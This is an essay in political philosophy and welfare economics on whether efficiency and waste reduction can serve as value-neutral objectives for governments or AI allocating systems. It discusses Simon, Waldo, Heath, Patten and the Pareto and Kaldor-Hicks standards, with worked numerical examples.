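# Whether efficiency and waste minimisation can serve as value-neutral objectives

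## The proposal and the meanings of "neutral"

An objective is a quantity that a decision-maker or an AI system is instructed to maximise or minimise. It is value-neutral if pursuing it doesn't require taking a side in disputes about what is good or just. Efficiency and waste reduction are the usual candidates, because almost any project goes better when it uses up less. Whether they are neutral is an old question in political philosophy, public administration theory and welfare economics, the branch of economics that evaluates policies. It is also a practical question for anyone writing the objective of an allocating system, meaning software that decides or recommends who gets a scarce resource.

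### The proposal

The case for the proposal starts from the fact that people hold incompatible views of how to live, so a government that organised its hospitals and budgets around one view would have to override the others. Yet nearly everyone regrets it when a child dies of an infection that a cheap course of antibiotics would have cured, when two towns fight for a year over a river and then accept the terms they were first offered, or when a warehouse of food rots while waiting for a signature. A monk, a stockbroker and a trade unionist would all rather these things hadn't happened, even if they disagree about what makes a good life. The proposal is therefore that the allocator should aim only at fewer avoidable deaths, less conflict and less waste. Citizens would decide everything contested for themselves, and would have more years, more peace and more resources for whatever they care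 about.

Life, peace and resources are useful for almost any plan, so the proposal claims more than a chance overlap of opinion. An allocator that supplies them seems to help everybody without choosing whom to help. People who hold power over strangers also have good reason to want a limit on their own discretion, and an instruction to minimise a number looks like such a limit. Outsiders can check the number much more easily than they can check an official's vision of human flourishing.

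The package is a composite with no single author. The most similar approach in writing about AI is probably *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020), which tries to be "somewhat neutral" between many common moral and political views and counts both wasted resources and forfeited cooperation as inefficiency. But the paper treats efficiency as one of four headings, alongside allocation, population and process, and names no single quantity to minimise.

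The package needs much more detail before it can serve as an objective. An avoidable death, for instance, is one that a stated standard of prevention or treatment would have prevented or postponed, so someone has to state the standard. Conflict and waste need definitions too. Because the three targets will sometimes compete for the same money, the objective also needs exchange rates that set how much of one target to give up for a unit of another.

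### Where the idea comes from

The engineering version is about a century old. In *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), the American economist Thorstein Veblen argued that business owners held industrial output below what their machines could deliver to keep prices up, and that engineers could run the same plant with far less waste. The technocracy movement, briefly popular in the United States in the early 1930s, turned similar ideas into a political programme in which technical experts would take over production from financiers and politicians and keep its accounts in units of energy instead of money. On this view, waste is something like heat loss from a boiler, which engineers can measure regardless of their politics.

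Economists made a different claim. Robbins (1932) defined economics as the study of how people use scarce means, which have alternative uses, to pursue their ends, and he concluded that the discipline is "entirely neutral between ends". The ends may be noble or base, so waging war has an economic aspect, as does hiring cooks and opera dancers. He did not think this allowed economists, or anyone else, to allocate resources neutrally, because his analysis takes the ranking of ends as given and someone has to supply it. Where a central authority owns the means of production, he wrote, its decisions must rest on its own valuations, because no price system registers those of consumers and producers. That authority resembles the allocator in the proposal. Robbins assigned policy advice to a separate branch, political economy, which in his view must include value judgments. Colander, in *What Was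 "It" that Robbins Was Defining?*, argues that later economists neglected this second part of his position.

By the end of the 1930s, a group of economists wanted to restore policy advice on a firmer basis. The obstacle was comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, likened this to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. The investigator could substitute a thermometer of his own, which Hicks dismissed as the way of the prophet and the social reformer. Or he could combine the readings, but he would then have to weight them, and equal weights are only one possible system. Hicks instead concentrated on changes that benefit some people without harming anyone else, since these require no comparison, and he credited this solution to his colleague Nicholas Kaldor. He thought that it yielded a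 theory of economic policy "immune from the objections" to its predecessors. Van Staveren (2007), in *The ethics of efficiency*, reports that economists generally still regard efficiency as value-neutral, a view she attacks.

### Four definitions and a grocery van

"Efficiency" covers several different things. A van that sells groceries in two villages, Upper and Lower, is enough to tell them apart.

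*Technical efficiency* means getting the most of a stated output from given inputs, or a stated output from the fewest inputs. The driver's round is technically inefficient if she burns ten litres of fuel when she could make the same stops at the same hours on eight.

A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Suppose the van reaches Upper at nine, when most people there are at work, and Lower at noon, when Upper's residents come home for lunch. Nobody in Lower minds which of the two times the van comes. Swapping the stops would therefore benefit Upper and leave nobody in Lower worse off.

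A state is *Pareto efficient* when no Pareto improvement on it is possible. This is a weaker standard than it sounds. A timetable that keeps the van in Upper all week and never sends it to Lower can be Pareto efficient if losing any hour would make Upper's residents worse off. Hicks acknowledged that his definition of an optimum leaves an indefinite number of optima, which differ in how they distribute wealth, and that society cannot reach many of them from its present position without making somebody worse off.

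The Pareto standards also depend on a baseline, the state of affairs from which one measures gains and losses. If the baseline is the all-Upper timetable, giving Lower even one weekly visit is a loss to Upper, so it is not a Pareto improvement. But switching to the all-Upper timetable harms Lower if the baseline is an even split. The definition does not specify which of these baselines to use.

The Pareto standard can't be used to judge most policies, because most policies hurt someone. Kaldor and Hicks tried to extend it. A change passes the *Kaldor-Hicks test* if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, whether or not they do. Suppose the van's owner wants to move a weekly stop from Lower to Upper. Forty households in Upper would each pay £3 a week for the extra stop, and twenty households in Lower would each need £4 a week to be as content as before. The winners could hand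 over £80 out of gains worth £120, so the move passes with £40 to spare, even if Lower receives nothing. Feldman explains in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* that this is why economists also speak of a "potential" Pareto improvement.

Kaldor developed the test in an argument about the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, Britain's restrictions on imported grain. The economist Roy Harrod had held that calling repeal a gain for the whole community required treating the landlords who lost and everyone who gained as equal in some sense. Robbins thought that assumption was unwarranted. According to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, Kaldor replied that the assumption was unnecessary because repeal was an improvement if the gainers could more than compensate the losers, and whether to pay them was a separate question.

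The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* describes two well-known defects in the test. First, on plausible ways of calculating the compensation, it can rank situation A above situation B and also B above A. Second, the test is unnecessary if the winners actually pay, since everyone then gains and the plain Pareto standard would have been enough, but without payment the losers remain losers. Unpaid compensation also tends to favour the rich, who can offer more for whatever they want. If Upper is the wealthier village, £3 may be what a household there would spend to avoid a five-minute drive, while the £4 in Lower represents a long walk home with heavy bags.

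### Four senses of "neutral"

"Neutral" is at least as ambiguous. In *Liberal Neutrality: A Compelling and Radical Principle*, Gaus complains that philosophers mostly know whether they are for or against neutrality but remain confused about what it is. He finds more readings of the idea than most analyses allow for, and four of them matter for the proposal.

A statement is *value-free* if it states only a fact, as in "The van burned ten litres on Tuesday." "The van wasted two litres on Tuesday" is less clearly value-free, because it implies that nothing worthwhile came of those two litres. The driver may have used them to take the coast road because she likes the view. No objective can be value-free in this sense, even if it uses a factual measure. The amount of fuel the van burns is a fact, but the aim of keeping it low has to come from someone who wants it low.

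A standard is *neutral between ends* if it is useful whatever the goal. This is close to what Robbins had in mind, and there is a strong case that technical efficiency qualifies, since a shorter route helps whether a van carries bread or stolen goods. The three-part package as a whole does not qualify, because "fewer deaths" and "less conflict" are themselves ends. An allocator that minimises deaths and conflict does not serve a people that would rather fight than live under a conqueror. Only the waste target could be neutral in this sense, and only after someone has decided what the resources are for.

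A policy is *neutral in justification* if it rests on reasons that all parties can accept. Political philosophers have worked mostly on this sense. In one common version, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, the state may not justify its actions by appeal to conceptions of the good that are open to reasonable disagreement. Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* (2012) uses a slightly different definition, under which the state violates neutrality when its fundamental reason for a policy involves a judgment about the value of a particular conception of the good. The proposal depends most on this sense of neutrality. Its defenders can admit that "save lives" is a value and add that no party to the dispute has good grounds to reject it.

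Finally, a policy is *neutral in effect* if it favours no party or way of life. On Patten's definition, a policy fails this test if it makes some conception of the good more or less successful, relative to an appropriate baseline, and the state does nothing to offset the difference. Success can mean having more adherents or making it easier for adherents to live as they wish. Hardly any policy is neutral in either respect. Legal protection of basic liberties makes it harder for dull and unpopular ways of life to keep members who could not leave under another regime. A fair distribution of income makes it harder for people with expensive tastes to live as they wish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* record that defenders of state neutrality usually mention this sense only to set it aside.

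A policy can be neutral in one sense but not in another, and Patten's main example is an established church. The legislators in his example have no idea whether any religion is true, but they give official status to the majority's church because they expect this to raise the state's authority in the eyes of many citizens and make it better at its other tasks. Their reason involves no judgment about the religion's worth, so the policy is neutral in justification as Patten defines it. But it advances one faith at the expense of the others, and most people would call it plainly non-neutral.

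The Stanford entry on perfectionism gives a version of this example in which the legislators promote the religion for the sake of civil peace, which is one of the proposal's three targets. An allocator with orders to minimise conflict might calculate that the easiest way is to subsidise the majority's church or language, or to discourage a minority whom the majority resents, and nothing in the objective rules this out. Some philosophers answer the religious case by tightening the principle so that the state may not pursue even a neutral end by aiming to promote some permissible ways of life over others. That seems sensible, but it restricts how the allocator may reach the target, and such a restriction has to come from outside the objective.

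A policy's failure to be neutral in effect should matter less than critics of the proposal sometimes suppose, since freedom of speech isn't neutral in effect either. Patten concludes that tests of intention count too many policies as neutral and tests of effect count almost none, and he recommends looking at how the state treats rival ways of life. In one example, a local authority opens a field to any team sport on the same terms. Many residents want softball and only a handful want cricket, so softball flourishes and the cricketers never have enough players for a team. Patten counts the policy as neutral because everyone got the same right to the field.

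A defender of the proposal might point out that a minimising allocator applies one rule to everybody, but that is weak support for claiming neutrality of this kind. Patten illustrates his distinction with a philanthropist who can give two worthy projects either equal money or whatever amounts bring them closest to equal success. An allocator that minimises a total does neither. It sends money wherever a pound reduces the total most, so a group whose problems are expensive to fix may receive little money and see little success.

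Another of Patten's points is more favourable to the proposal. A decision to be neutral can rest on reasons that are not themselves neutral. The United States might stay out of a quarrel between Denmark and Norway to keep the friendship of Sweden, which has also stayed out. Similarly, a defender could say openly that the package rests on a moral conviction, for instance that people should have the means to live as they think best, and still maintain that it takes no side in the disputes that arise once everyone has those means. This version of the proposal is more modest and better, but it gives up the hope of avoiding moral argument altogether, which for some supporters was the main attraction.

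Distinguishing the four senses also makes it easier to notice a common mistake, which is to show that something is neutral in one sense and then treat it as neutral in another. Suppose a health minister shows that her waiting-list figures are accurate, which is a value-free finding, and then asks the patients at the bottom of the list to accept their place as fair. The finding gives them no reason to, because the accuracy of a measure is not evidence that everyone can accept the goal. Even a goal that everyone accepts in general terms may heavily burden some of them in practice.

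There are four competing positions on the proposal. The first, made influential by the administrative theorist Herbert Simon, is that efficiency is neutral because it is a tool that can serve any goal. Others, including the philosopher Joseph Heath and, more cautiously, Bostrom and colleagues, treat efficiency as a goal in its own right that people with very different values can all accept. Critics such as van Staveren hold that every efficiency standard depends on value judgments, because someone has to decide what counts as an output and what counts as a cost. The fourth position is that we should stop looking for a neutral objective, and that whoever sets an objective should choose it openly and be accountable for the choice.

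## Efficiency as a neutral tool for any goal

The best-known defence of efficiency as a neutral tool is in *Administrative Behavior* (1947) by Herbert Simon, an American political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics. The book rejected much of the advice then taught to public managers. Simon had already criticised one piece of that advice, the principle that specialisation makes an organisation more efficient, in *The Proverbs of Administration* (1946). A health department can specialise its nurses by district, so that each does all the nursing in one area, or by task, so that one examines schoolchildren and another visits tuberculosis patients. The principle gives no reason to prefer either plan. Rewording it as "specialise in whichever way is more efficient" doesn't help, because the department still has to find out which way that is.

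### Simon's separation of facts from values

Simon wanted a real science of administration to replace such proverbs. *Demons, Spirits, and Elephants* (Dubnick, 2018) traces Simon's idea of science to Rudolf Carnap, a logical positivist whose courses he attended at the University of Chicago. Logical positivists held that a statement about the world belongs to science only if observation could verify it. Observation could verify "The bridge will hold ten tonnes" but not "Cruelty is wrong". Decisions rest on both kinds of statement, so Simon proposed to separate the two kinds.

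Suppose a town council is considering spending £150,000 on a second ambulance. It needs factual premises, such as that the ambulance would cut the average wait from fourteen minutes to nine, which a trial run could test. It also needs value premises. On Simon's view, no trial could confirm that shorter waits matter more than a new roof for the library. Experts can check the facts, but someone with the authority to choose the values has to supply them, usually elected representatives in a democracy.

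Efficiency becomes relevant once the council has chosen its goal. Under Simon's criterion, a decision-maker with fixed resources should pick the alternative that produces the most of a given end. If a better dispatch system would cut the average wait by six minutes for the same £150,000, the council should buy that instead of the ambulance. An army that wanted the town's wounded to die before help arrived could use the same criterion to decide which road to block.

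In *What could possibly be wrong with “efficiency”?*, Mintzberg (2017) reports that Simon called efficiency a value-free and completely neutral concept. Efficiency is neutral between goals, since a council and an army can use it equally well, but any instruction to apply it involves a value judgement.

Business theory, as Simon described it, states the conditions under which a firm maximises profit. Its claims are about what a firm should do if it wants profit, so it doesn't have to argue that profit is good, and a reader who despises profit can still accept them. Simon hoped for a practical science of administration with the same structure. In a later paper, he similarly defined one kind of rationality as behaviour that suits given goals within given conditions, so that the only relevant fact about the actor is their goals. Spender (2024), in *Simon and Knight*, uses as an epigraph Simon's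 statement that reason "goes to work only after" it has received its premises, which include "should's" as well as "is's".

None of this made Simon indifferent to politics. Dubnick describes the Chicago political scientists who influenced him as progressives and New Dealers. Simon wrote in 1993 that they had managed, to a limited extent, to keep their work as scientists separate from their role as citizens, and that scholars should still try to do so.

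*The Case for Value Neutrality in Public Administration* (Pearson, 2016) defends a strict version of this separation. Pearson, a retired analyst for the US federal government, wants academic public administration to be as neutral as chemistry. He argues that legislatures and courts have already settled many value questions through rules about discrimination, wages, workplace safety and freedom of information. In his view, administrators should deliver services as efficiently as they can within those rules, and scholars should help them do it. A scholar may study whether an agency would save money by contracting out less of its work, or compare health insurance systems. If she wants to argue that the United States ought to adopt universal insurance, she should take off her "science hat" and do so in her "citizen hat".

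The arrangement has some merit, since voters can dismiss a legislator but not a professor. But Pearson says that the field needs no normative position "beyond rule of law and efficiency", which suggests that efficiency is itself a normative position. He also accepts that practitioners make value judgments all the time, for instance when a superior presses them to put the quality of a programme ahead of customer service. The neutrality he defends therefore applies to people who study agencies but not to those who run them, and a system that allocates ambulances or hospital beds is doing a practitioner's work.

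### Efficient at producing what?

In *The Administrative State* (1948), Dwight Waldo, a political theorist who became Simon's main opponent in the field, argued that things are efficient or inefficient only for some purpose. A large-bore rifle is more efficient than a bag of meat for killing a bear, but the meat is better for keeping the bear alive. Simon could have agreed. The problem arises when someone asks for efficiency as such, without stating a purpose.

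In *The fallacy of the equity-efficiency trade off*, Reidpath, Olafsdottir and colleagues (2012) define efficiency as output divided by input. The idea comes from engines, which turn heat into motion, only some of which does useful work. To calculate an engine's efficiency, one has to know which motion is useful, and that depends on what people want from the engine. A health system has far more outputs than an engine, including operations, years of life, relief from depression and a narrower gap between rich and poor. Somebody has to decide which of these to count before anyone can calculate the system's efficiency. An instruction to maximise efficiency is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a goal.

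A hospital with the same accounts and the same patients can be efficient or inefficient depending on the goal it is measured against. Suppose it spends £10 million a year, as does a neighbouring hospital. It performs 5,000 operations and the neighbour performs 4,000, so it is more efficient per operation, with each costing £2,000 against the neighbour's £2,500. But many of its operations are cataract removals, while the neighbour's surgeons mostly treat hearts. Its patients gain 6,000 years of life in total and the neighbour's gain 8,000, so it is less efficient per year of life gained. If the regional health board mainly wants to help the poorest district, the hospital is again the more efficient of the two, because it already runs an evening clinic there and adds 2,000 years to residents' lives, twice as many as its neighbour does.

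This is also why Reidpath and colleagues object to the common claim that health systems face a trade-off between equity and efficiency. Equity is something a health system might produce, whereas efficiency is a relation between what the system produces and what it uses up. A government that wanted only a fair distribution of health could pursue that efficiently too. Le Grand (1990) had made a similar argument in *Equity versus efficiency*. Equity and efficiency both appear high on most lists of welfare policy aims, but in his view they don't belong on the same list, because efficiency has meaning only relative to aims already adopted.

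An anti-smoking campaign might lengthen everybody's life but add more years for the well-off, who are more ready to act on the advice. People would naturally call this campaign efficient but inequitable, meaning that it raised the total number of years lived but widened the gap between classes. A government might want both a high total and a narrow gap, but may have to give up some of one to get more of the other.

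Reidpath and colleagues go too far when they call the equity-efficiency trade-off meaningless. Most people who read "efficiency" in a health journal take it to mean total health gains, and the conflict between that total and its distribution is real. The economist Arthur Okun, who popularised the "big tradeoff" in 1975, also used the word narrowly, to mean market efficiency. But the shorthand does some harm because, as Reidpath and colleagues point out, it makes health gains look like the real goal of the system and leaves supporters of any other goal to justify it.

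A bus route can be cheap per mile but expensive per passenger, and neither figure measures whether the route gets people without cars to work. *Does Frederick Taylor's ghost still haunt the halls of government?* examines how definitions of efficiency in public transport have changed and argues that efficiency in the public sector gets its meaning from a political framework.

Even after someone has named the output, the ratio makes a poor goal. Suppose a vaccination clinic reaches 1,000 people with its first £10,000, because they live nearby, and would reach 2,100 people in all if it spent £30,000. The larger programme protects 1,100 more people, but its efficiency is 70 people per £1,000 instead of 100. A manager who sought only the highest ratio would stop at £10,000. Simon's criterion avoids this result by holding resources fixed, but somebody still has to decide how much public money to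 spend on vaccination, which is another value judgment. The size of the budget can also change which policy is more efficient. Reidpath and colleagues describe one policy that is more efficient when inputs are low and another that is more efficient when they are high.

### The pull towards what is easy to count

A defender of the tool view can accept all this and reply that elected representatives will choose the output. Mintzberg, a management scholar, thinks the tool would be biased even then. When people hear that a restaurant is efficient, he says, most think of fast service and few think of the food. If a house is efficient, they think of its energy bills, although hardly anyone buys a house for those. He argues that "efficiency" in practice means measurable efficiency, and so favours whatever people can measure best.

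He had developed the argument and its consequences in *A Note on that Dirty Word “Efficiency”* (1982). Costs are typically easier to measure than benefits, so a drive for efficiency often becomes a drive to cut costs. Economic costs are easier to measure than social costs, so social costs can grow unrecorded. Economic benefits are also easier to measure than social ones, so an organisation may gradually give up the social ones.

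The hospital with 5,000 operations shows how this can happen without bad faith. Suppose its managers cut £500,000 from the hours that nurses spend sitting with frightened patients and explaining what to do at home. The surgeons still perform 5,000 operations, so the cost of each falls from £2,000 to £1,900 and the hospital reports a gain in efficiency. Some patients go home confused and take the wrong pills. Their daughters take time off work to look after them, but the hospital's budget doesn't include the wages they lose. A cut to surgeons would have been noticed, because the number of operations would have fallen.

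Mintzberg's evidence is thin. Word association shows how people use "efficient" in conversation, not how a careful analyst would use it, and he cites the collapsed factory in Bangladesh as an example while only betting that it was very efficient. Simon can also reasonably answer that a ratio that omits a benefit is wrong, and that the remedy is better measurement. The hospital, for example, could telephone its patients a week after they leave. But nobody has an adequate measure for some benefits, such as Mintzberg's example of what a child really learns in a classroom. An official then has to guess at the benefit or leave it out, and leaving it out amounts to valuing it at zero. So even if the definition of efficiency is neutral between ends, applying it tends to favour people whose ends are easy to measure. The proxies used in AI systems raise the same problem.

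In *After Virtue* (1981), the moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre raises a related doubt about the people who apply the tool. He describes the manager as a characteristic figure of modern life, someone who treats ends as given and claims expertise only in reaching them. MacIntyre doesn't think this makes the manager morally neutral. In his view, managing people effectively consists largely in manipulating them into behaving as the organisation requires, which is a moral matter whatever the organisation is for. He also doubts that managers have the expertise they claim, because it would require reliable laws of human behaviour and he thinks the social sciences haven't found any with enough predictive power.

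"Manipulation" seems too strong a word for a lot of ordinary management. The head of a ward can explain a new rota to the nurses and change it when they object. MacIntyre is more convincing about how efficiency is measured, because the nurses' hours are an input in the ratio, like electricity. If shorter shifts would make the nurses happier and the patients no healthier, an analyst who counts only patients' health will record the change as a cost with no benefit. A manager makes a value judgement by either counting the nurses' happiness as an output or leaving it out. MacIntyre's doubt about expertise is more convincing in some fields than in others. A hospital can forecast fairly well how many beds it will need in January, but nobody can forecast as well which concession will prevent a civil war.

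### Simon's reply to Waldo

Simon and Waldo argued with each other in the *American Political Science Review* in 1952. Waldo had written that the idea of efficiency as value-neutral was a major obstacle to a theory of democratic administration. He argued that anyone who called efficiency neutral and also made it the central concept of a science of administration was committed to nihilism, "so long as the prescription is actually followed". Waldo also said that Simon made his outstanding contributions when he ignored his own methodology.

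Simon, Drucker and Waldo (1952) continued the argument in the next issue, in *Development of Theory of Democratic Administration*. Simon replied that a scientist isn't flattered to hear that his conclusions are good but don't follow from his premises. In the passages Dubnick quotes, he complained that Waldo neither defined his key terms nor set out his premises systematically, and that he skipped from philosophy to psychology to history and back. Simon added that political theory tolerated a standard of rigour too low to pass an elementary logic course. He said political theorists who wanted to protect democracy from positivism should learn enough modern logic to attack the positivists on their own ground.

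This is a fair complaint about Waldo's prose, and Waldo admitted in a footnote that he suddenly felt self-conscious about it, but it doesn't answer the charge of nihilism. Simon's own book contains a better answer. He never told administrators to follow efficiency and nothing else, because on his account nobody can apply the criterion until someone has supplied a value premise. Waldo's charge therefore doesn't apply to Simon. It applies to anyone who proposes efficiency as a complete objective, because an allocator told only to be efficient would have no reason to prefer a live bear to a dead one.

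Waldo's other footnotes raise a harder problem, about where the value premises come from. He accused the positivists of dismissing questions of value while admitting that every decision rests partly on unproven values. When asked about any particular value, he wrote, they point to an escalator that keeps going up and never arrives. For example, a hospital manager cuts waiting times because the minister told her to, and the minister acts on the authority of parliament, but Simon's science offers no way to establish that parliament's authority is legitimate. This is not a defect in a science that deals only with means, but a government that pursues efficiency still has to argue about ends, even if the argument takes place in another part of government.

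Ends and means are also harder to separate than the ambulance example suggests. Diamantopoulos (2007) argues that the ethical and factual aspects of administrative decisions are almost impossible to separate strictly. Simon conceded in *Administrative Behavior* that the available means are seldom neutral in value. The dispatch system that saves six minutes might do so by tracking every resident's phone. A council that cares about privacy would have to decide how many minutes saved would justify the tracking. Simon's scheme can account for this, but only by adding another value premise.

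When the American Society for Public Administration gave Simon its Dwight Waldo Award in 1995, he said that he and Waldo had differed in their priorities, but that their visions had not really conflicted. On the narrow question of efficiency, that seems about right. Both men thought that values had to come from somewhere other than efficiency, and they disagreed about whether a science of administration should discuss them.

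Efficiency still has a useful but conditional neutrality. If the hospital finds a supplier who sells the same drugs for half the price, people who want more operations, more years of life or more help for the poorest district can all welcome the change without settling their dispute. They will have to settle it when the hospital decides how to spend the savings. A government would need to name an output that all of them could accept before it could use efficiency as an objective in its own right, and the usual candidate is the satisfaction of their own preferences.

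## Efficiency as a goal that everyone can accept

Welfare economists usually let each person judge what makes her better off. A government that aims at Pareto efficiency therefore does not have to decide which activities are worthwhile, and it never has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. If a clinic can move an appointment so that a patient keeps a day's wages, and no other patient minds, a nun and a gambler can both approve of the change, whatever they think of how the patient will spend the money.

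Joseph Heath, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, has made an unusually full case that everyone can accept efficiency as a goal. In *Three Normative Models of the Welfare State*, Heath (2011) treats the Pareto principle as a moral principle and calls the view that efficiency is value-free "rather self-evidently false". He restates the principle as a demand to eliminate "gratuitous suffering", because an inefficient arrangement leaves someone worse off than necessary without benefiting anyone else. A tax that takes £100 from a cleaner and gives it to a banker at least helps the banker, whereas £100 lost in a fire helps no one.

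Heath claims that efficiency is neutral in how it can be justified. Arguments for equality create opponents because they call for some people to give things up. Endörfer and Larue (2024), in *What’s the Point of Efficiency?*, quote his view that efficiency arguments "do not necessarily create an oppositional constituency". Even so, a strict egalitarian may object to a change that enriches the rich and leaves the poor as they were, since it widens the gap. But most people who care about equality also care about how well people live, and would hesitate to give up a gain that leaves nobody worse off.

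The principle also requires more than people achieve on their own. In *A Market Failures Approach to Justice in Health*, Horne and Heath call it "essentially a no-waste principle" and point out that sensible individuals often waste gains. In a team that shares its pay equally, each member may do best by slacking, although all would be better off if nobody slacked. Much of Heath's work is about the institutions that can solve such problems.

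### Insurance and the welfare state

Heath argues that the welfare state's main role is to correct market failures, in which voluntary exchange leaves mutual gains unrealised. Unlike a firm, a state can compel everyone in its territory to pay, so it can supply pest control or national defence without free riders. Many people instead see the welfare state as a way of taking from the rich and giving to the poor, and others think it exists to keep goods such as health care off the market.

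Heath's main example is insurance. He cites a Dutch study in which people's health care cost an average of €14,908 in their last year of life and €1,102 in other years. The standard deviation for the last year, which measures how widely costs vary, was €18,751. Heath infers that if everyone set aside €34,000, more than 15% would still run short. He makes a similar calculation for pensions, in which someone who retires at 65 can expect to live to about 80, but more than 15% of people will be retired for over 30 years. He seems to assume that costs and lifespans follow a bell curve, and both percentages are probably too high. His argument still holds, because people who save alone will mostly save far too much or far too little, while members of a pool need to save only about the average.

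A pension pool transfers money from members who die young to those who live long, so some members end up worse off. Heath still counts it as a Pareto improvement because he judges it *ex ante*, before anyone knows who will be lucky. *Two kinds of social cooperation* applies this reasoning to the investment risk in collective pensions. Even members whose own investments would have done well benefit *ex ante*, because the pool protects them against the risk of doing badly.

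Horne and Heath use food to test the theory. People need food as much as they need medicine, yet governments mostly give the poor money or vouchers to buy it and leave farms and shops privately owned. England's National Health Service, by contrast, employs about 1.5 million people. If equality were the whole reason for public health care, they argue, giving people cash would be enough there too. The difference is that food markets work fairly well, whereas patients can't easily judge treatments, shop around in an emergency or predict what care they will need.

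Heath also points out that public spending grew as a share of the economy through most of the twentieth century, under parties of the left and the right. He thinks this is easier to explain if the main programmes benefit nearly everyone. He overstates the pattern when he includes Margaret Thatcher's government, since the British share fell in the later 1980s. An ageing population that votes for its own pensions would also raise the share under any party.

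The *ex ante* argument is weaker when people already know something about their risks. Suppose half the residents of a town have a 1% chance of needing a £50,000 operation and the other half have a 10% chance. A single premium would have to be £2,750 to cover the costs. A healthy resident, whose expected cost is £500, might pay at most £700 for peace of mind, so a compulsory scheme at £2,750 makes her worse off before anyone falls ill. Economists say there is *adverse selection* when people like her tend to stay out, and it is one of the market failures that Heath wants the state to correct by making everyone join.

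Heath could judge the scheme from a point before she knew her risk, perhaps before her birth, and then she gains like everyone else. But that baseline is a choice. Someone who asks her to set aside what she knows about her own health is appealing to her sense of fairness rather than her advantage.

### Officials whom nobody elected

In *The Machinery of Government* (2020), Heath uses the same principle to defend the power of civil servants. Laws leave them a great deal to decide, such as how much dust a factory worker can safely breathe. Legislators have authority because voters chose them, but officials need another source. Verret-Hamelin explains in *La vocation libérale du bureaucrate* (2021) that Heath bases officials' authority on three liberal principles: efficiency, equality and liberty. Heath considers efficiency the least controversial. Applying equality means settling conflicts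 between people, so he thinks officials should stick to the modest version contained in the rule of law, which is to apply the rules consistently and predictably.

Officials pursue efficiency through cost-benefit analysis, which compares what people would pay for a project with what others would pay to avoid it. In Verret-Hamelin's example, a town can sell an empty plot to a developer or turn it into a park. The analyst compares the value residents put on the park with the value the developer puts on the land, without asking whether playing football is nobler than building flats. Heath's chapter *Cost-Benefit Analysis as an Expression of Liberal Neutrality* argues that cost-benefit analysis is better understood as the state's attempt to avoid taking sides than as a form of utilitarianism.

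A sale disappoints the residents and a park disappoints the developer, so neither choice is a Pareto improvement on the other. The analyst ranks them by setting gains against losses, as the Kaldor-Hicks test does. Officials therefore draw their authority from the Pareto principle but apply a different one. Heath partly accepts the need for other standards. He wants individual rights to limit what an analysis can recommend, and he allows extra weight for poorer people, to offset the advantage that willingness to pay gives the rich. These corrections are sensible, but whoever sets the weight decides how much a poor household's wishes count, and the weight can't be derived from the Pareto principle.

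Verret-Hamelin adds that animals and future generations do not pay for anything, so their interests count only if people alive today care about them. The analysis also treats preferences as fixed, when public debate might change them. Alexander Schaefer, reviewing the book for the Independent Institute, worries that even well-meaning experts will base their idea of the public interest on a narrow range of experience. He would let a safety agency decide how much dust is dangerous but let a court decide whether the agency may fine a factory.

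### Agreement about direction

Bostrom and colleagues look for common ground in another way, in a paper on superintelligent AI, meaning machines that greatly exceed human cognitive abilities. They try to stay fairly neutral between ideologies by recommending directions of policy change instead of an ideal end state. Suppose one minister gives economic equality a weight of 2 out of 10 and another gives it 8. Bostrom and colleagues ask whether the arrival of superintelligence would give both ministers reason to raise their weights, for instance to 3 and 9, without trying to decide which minister is right. They call the pattern of such shifts, across many political starting points, a "vector field".

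Efficiency suits this method, which treats an outcome as inefficient if it is Pareto inferior to another possible outcome. Superintelligence could increase the world's productive capacity so much that almost every party would have more to lose by wasting the opportunity. The method also excludes advice that is the same for each party only in its wording. If new weapons gave two countries more reason to harm each other, "attack each other more" would fit both countries' incentives, but neither would want both to follow it.

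But the two ministers still disagree at 3 and 9, and a government that has to set a budget needs one figure. Bostrom and colleagues face a similar problem within efficiency itself. They want life from Earth to reach its full potential eventually, and they want progress to come soon enough for people alive now to enjoy it. They concede that the relative weight of these aims depends on an actor's values. A woman of 80 who hopes that superintelligence will cure ageing may accept a faster and riskier path than someone who cares mostly about the next thousand years. Both would welcome a path that was faster and safer. If there isn't one, they can't use efficiency to decide how much safety to give up for speed.

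### Three plans for two districts

The same problem arises in ordinary public health. A government can choose one of three plans, which would prevent different numbers of deaths in two districts, Hill and Harbour.

| Plan | Hill | Harbour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70 | 20 | 90 |
| Y | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Z | 35 | 35 | 70 |

If each district counts as one party, the Pareto principle rules out Z, because Y averts five more deaths in each. It can't rank X against Y, because Hill does better under X and Harbour does better under Y. A government that wants to avert the most deaths overall picks X, while one that gives priority to the district with fewer deaths averted picks Y, since the lower district figure is 40 under Y and 20 under X.

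The government might compromise by giving each death averted in Harbour more weight than one in Hill. If the weight is 1.4 times as great, X still wins by 98 to 96, but at 1.6 times, Y wins by 104 to 102. X and Y tie at 1.5, and the Pareto principle does not help decide whether the right weight is higher or lower.

People can agree to reject Z as inefficient without agreeing that every efficient option is better. X is Pareto efficient and Z isn't, but X averts 15 fewer deaths than Z in Harbour. A minister who always put the worse-off district first would choose Y, but if Y became unavailable, she would prefer Z to X.

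Treating a district as a single party also hides which people survive. The 40 people Y saves in Harbour may not include all of the 35 Z would save, and anyone who would live only under Z has a strong objection to Y. Everyone has reason to prefer Y only if nobody yet knows who will fall ill and Y gives each resident a better chance, so agreement depends on when people are asked, as it does with pensions.

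### When efficiencies conflict

Hill and Harbour disagree about how to share benefits, and most economists would concede that Pareto efficiency can't settle that. Bennett (2020), in *The choice of efficiencies and the necessity of politics*, shows that such disagreements also arise within policies designed purely to promote efficiency. He starts from Heath's own list of five ways people gain by cooperating: producing on a larger scale, trading, pooling their risks, binding themselves in advance and passing on information. Arrangements that help with one of these can hinder another.

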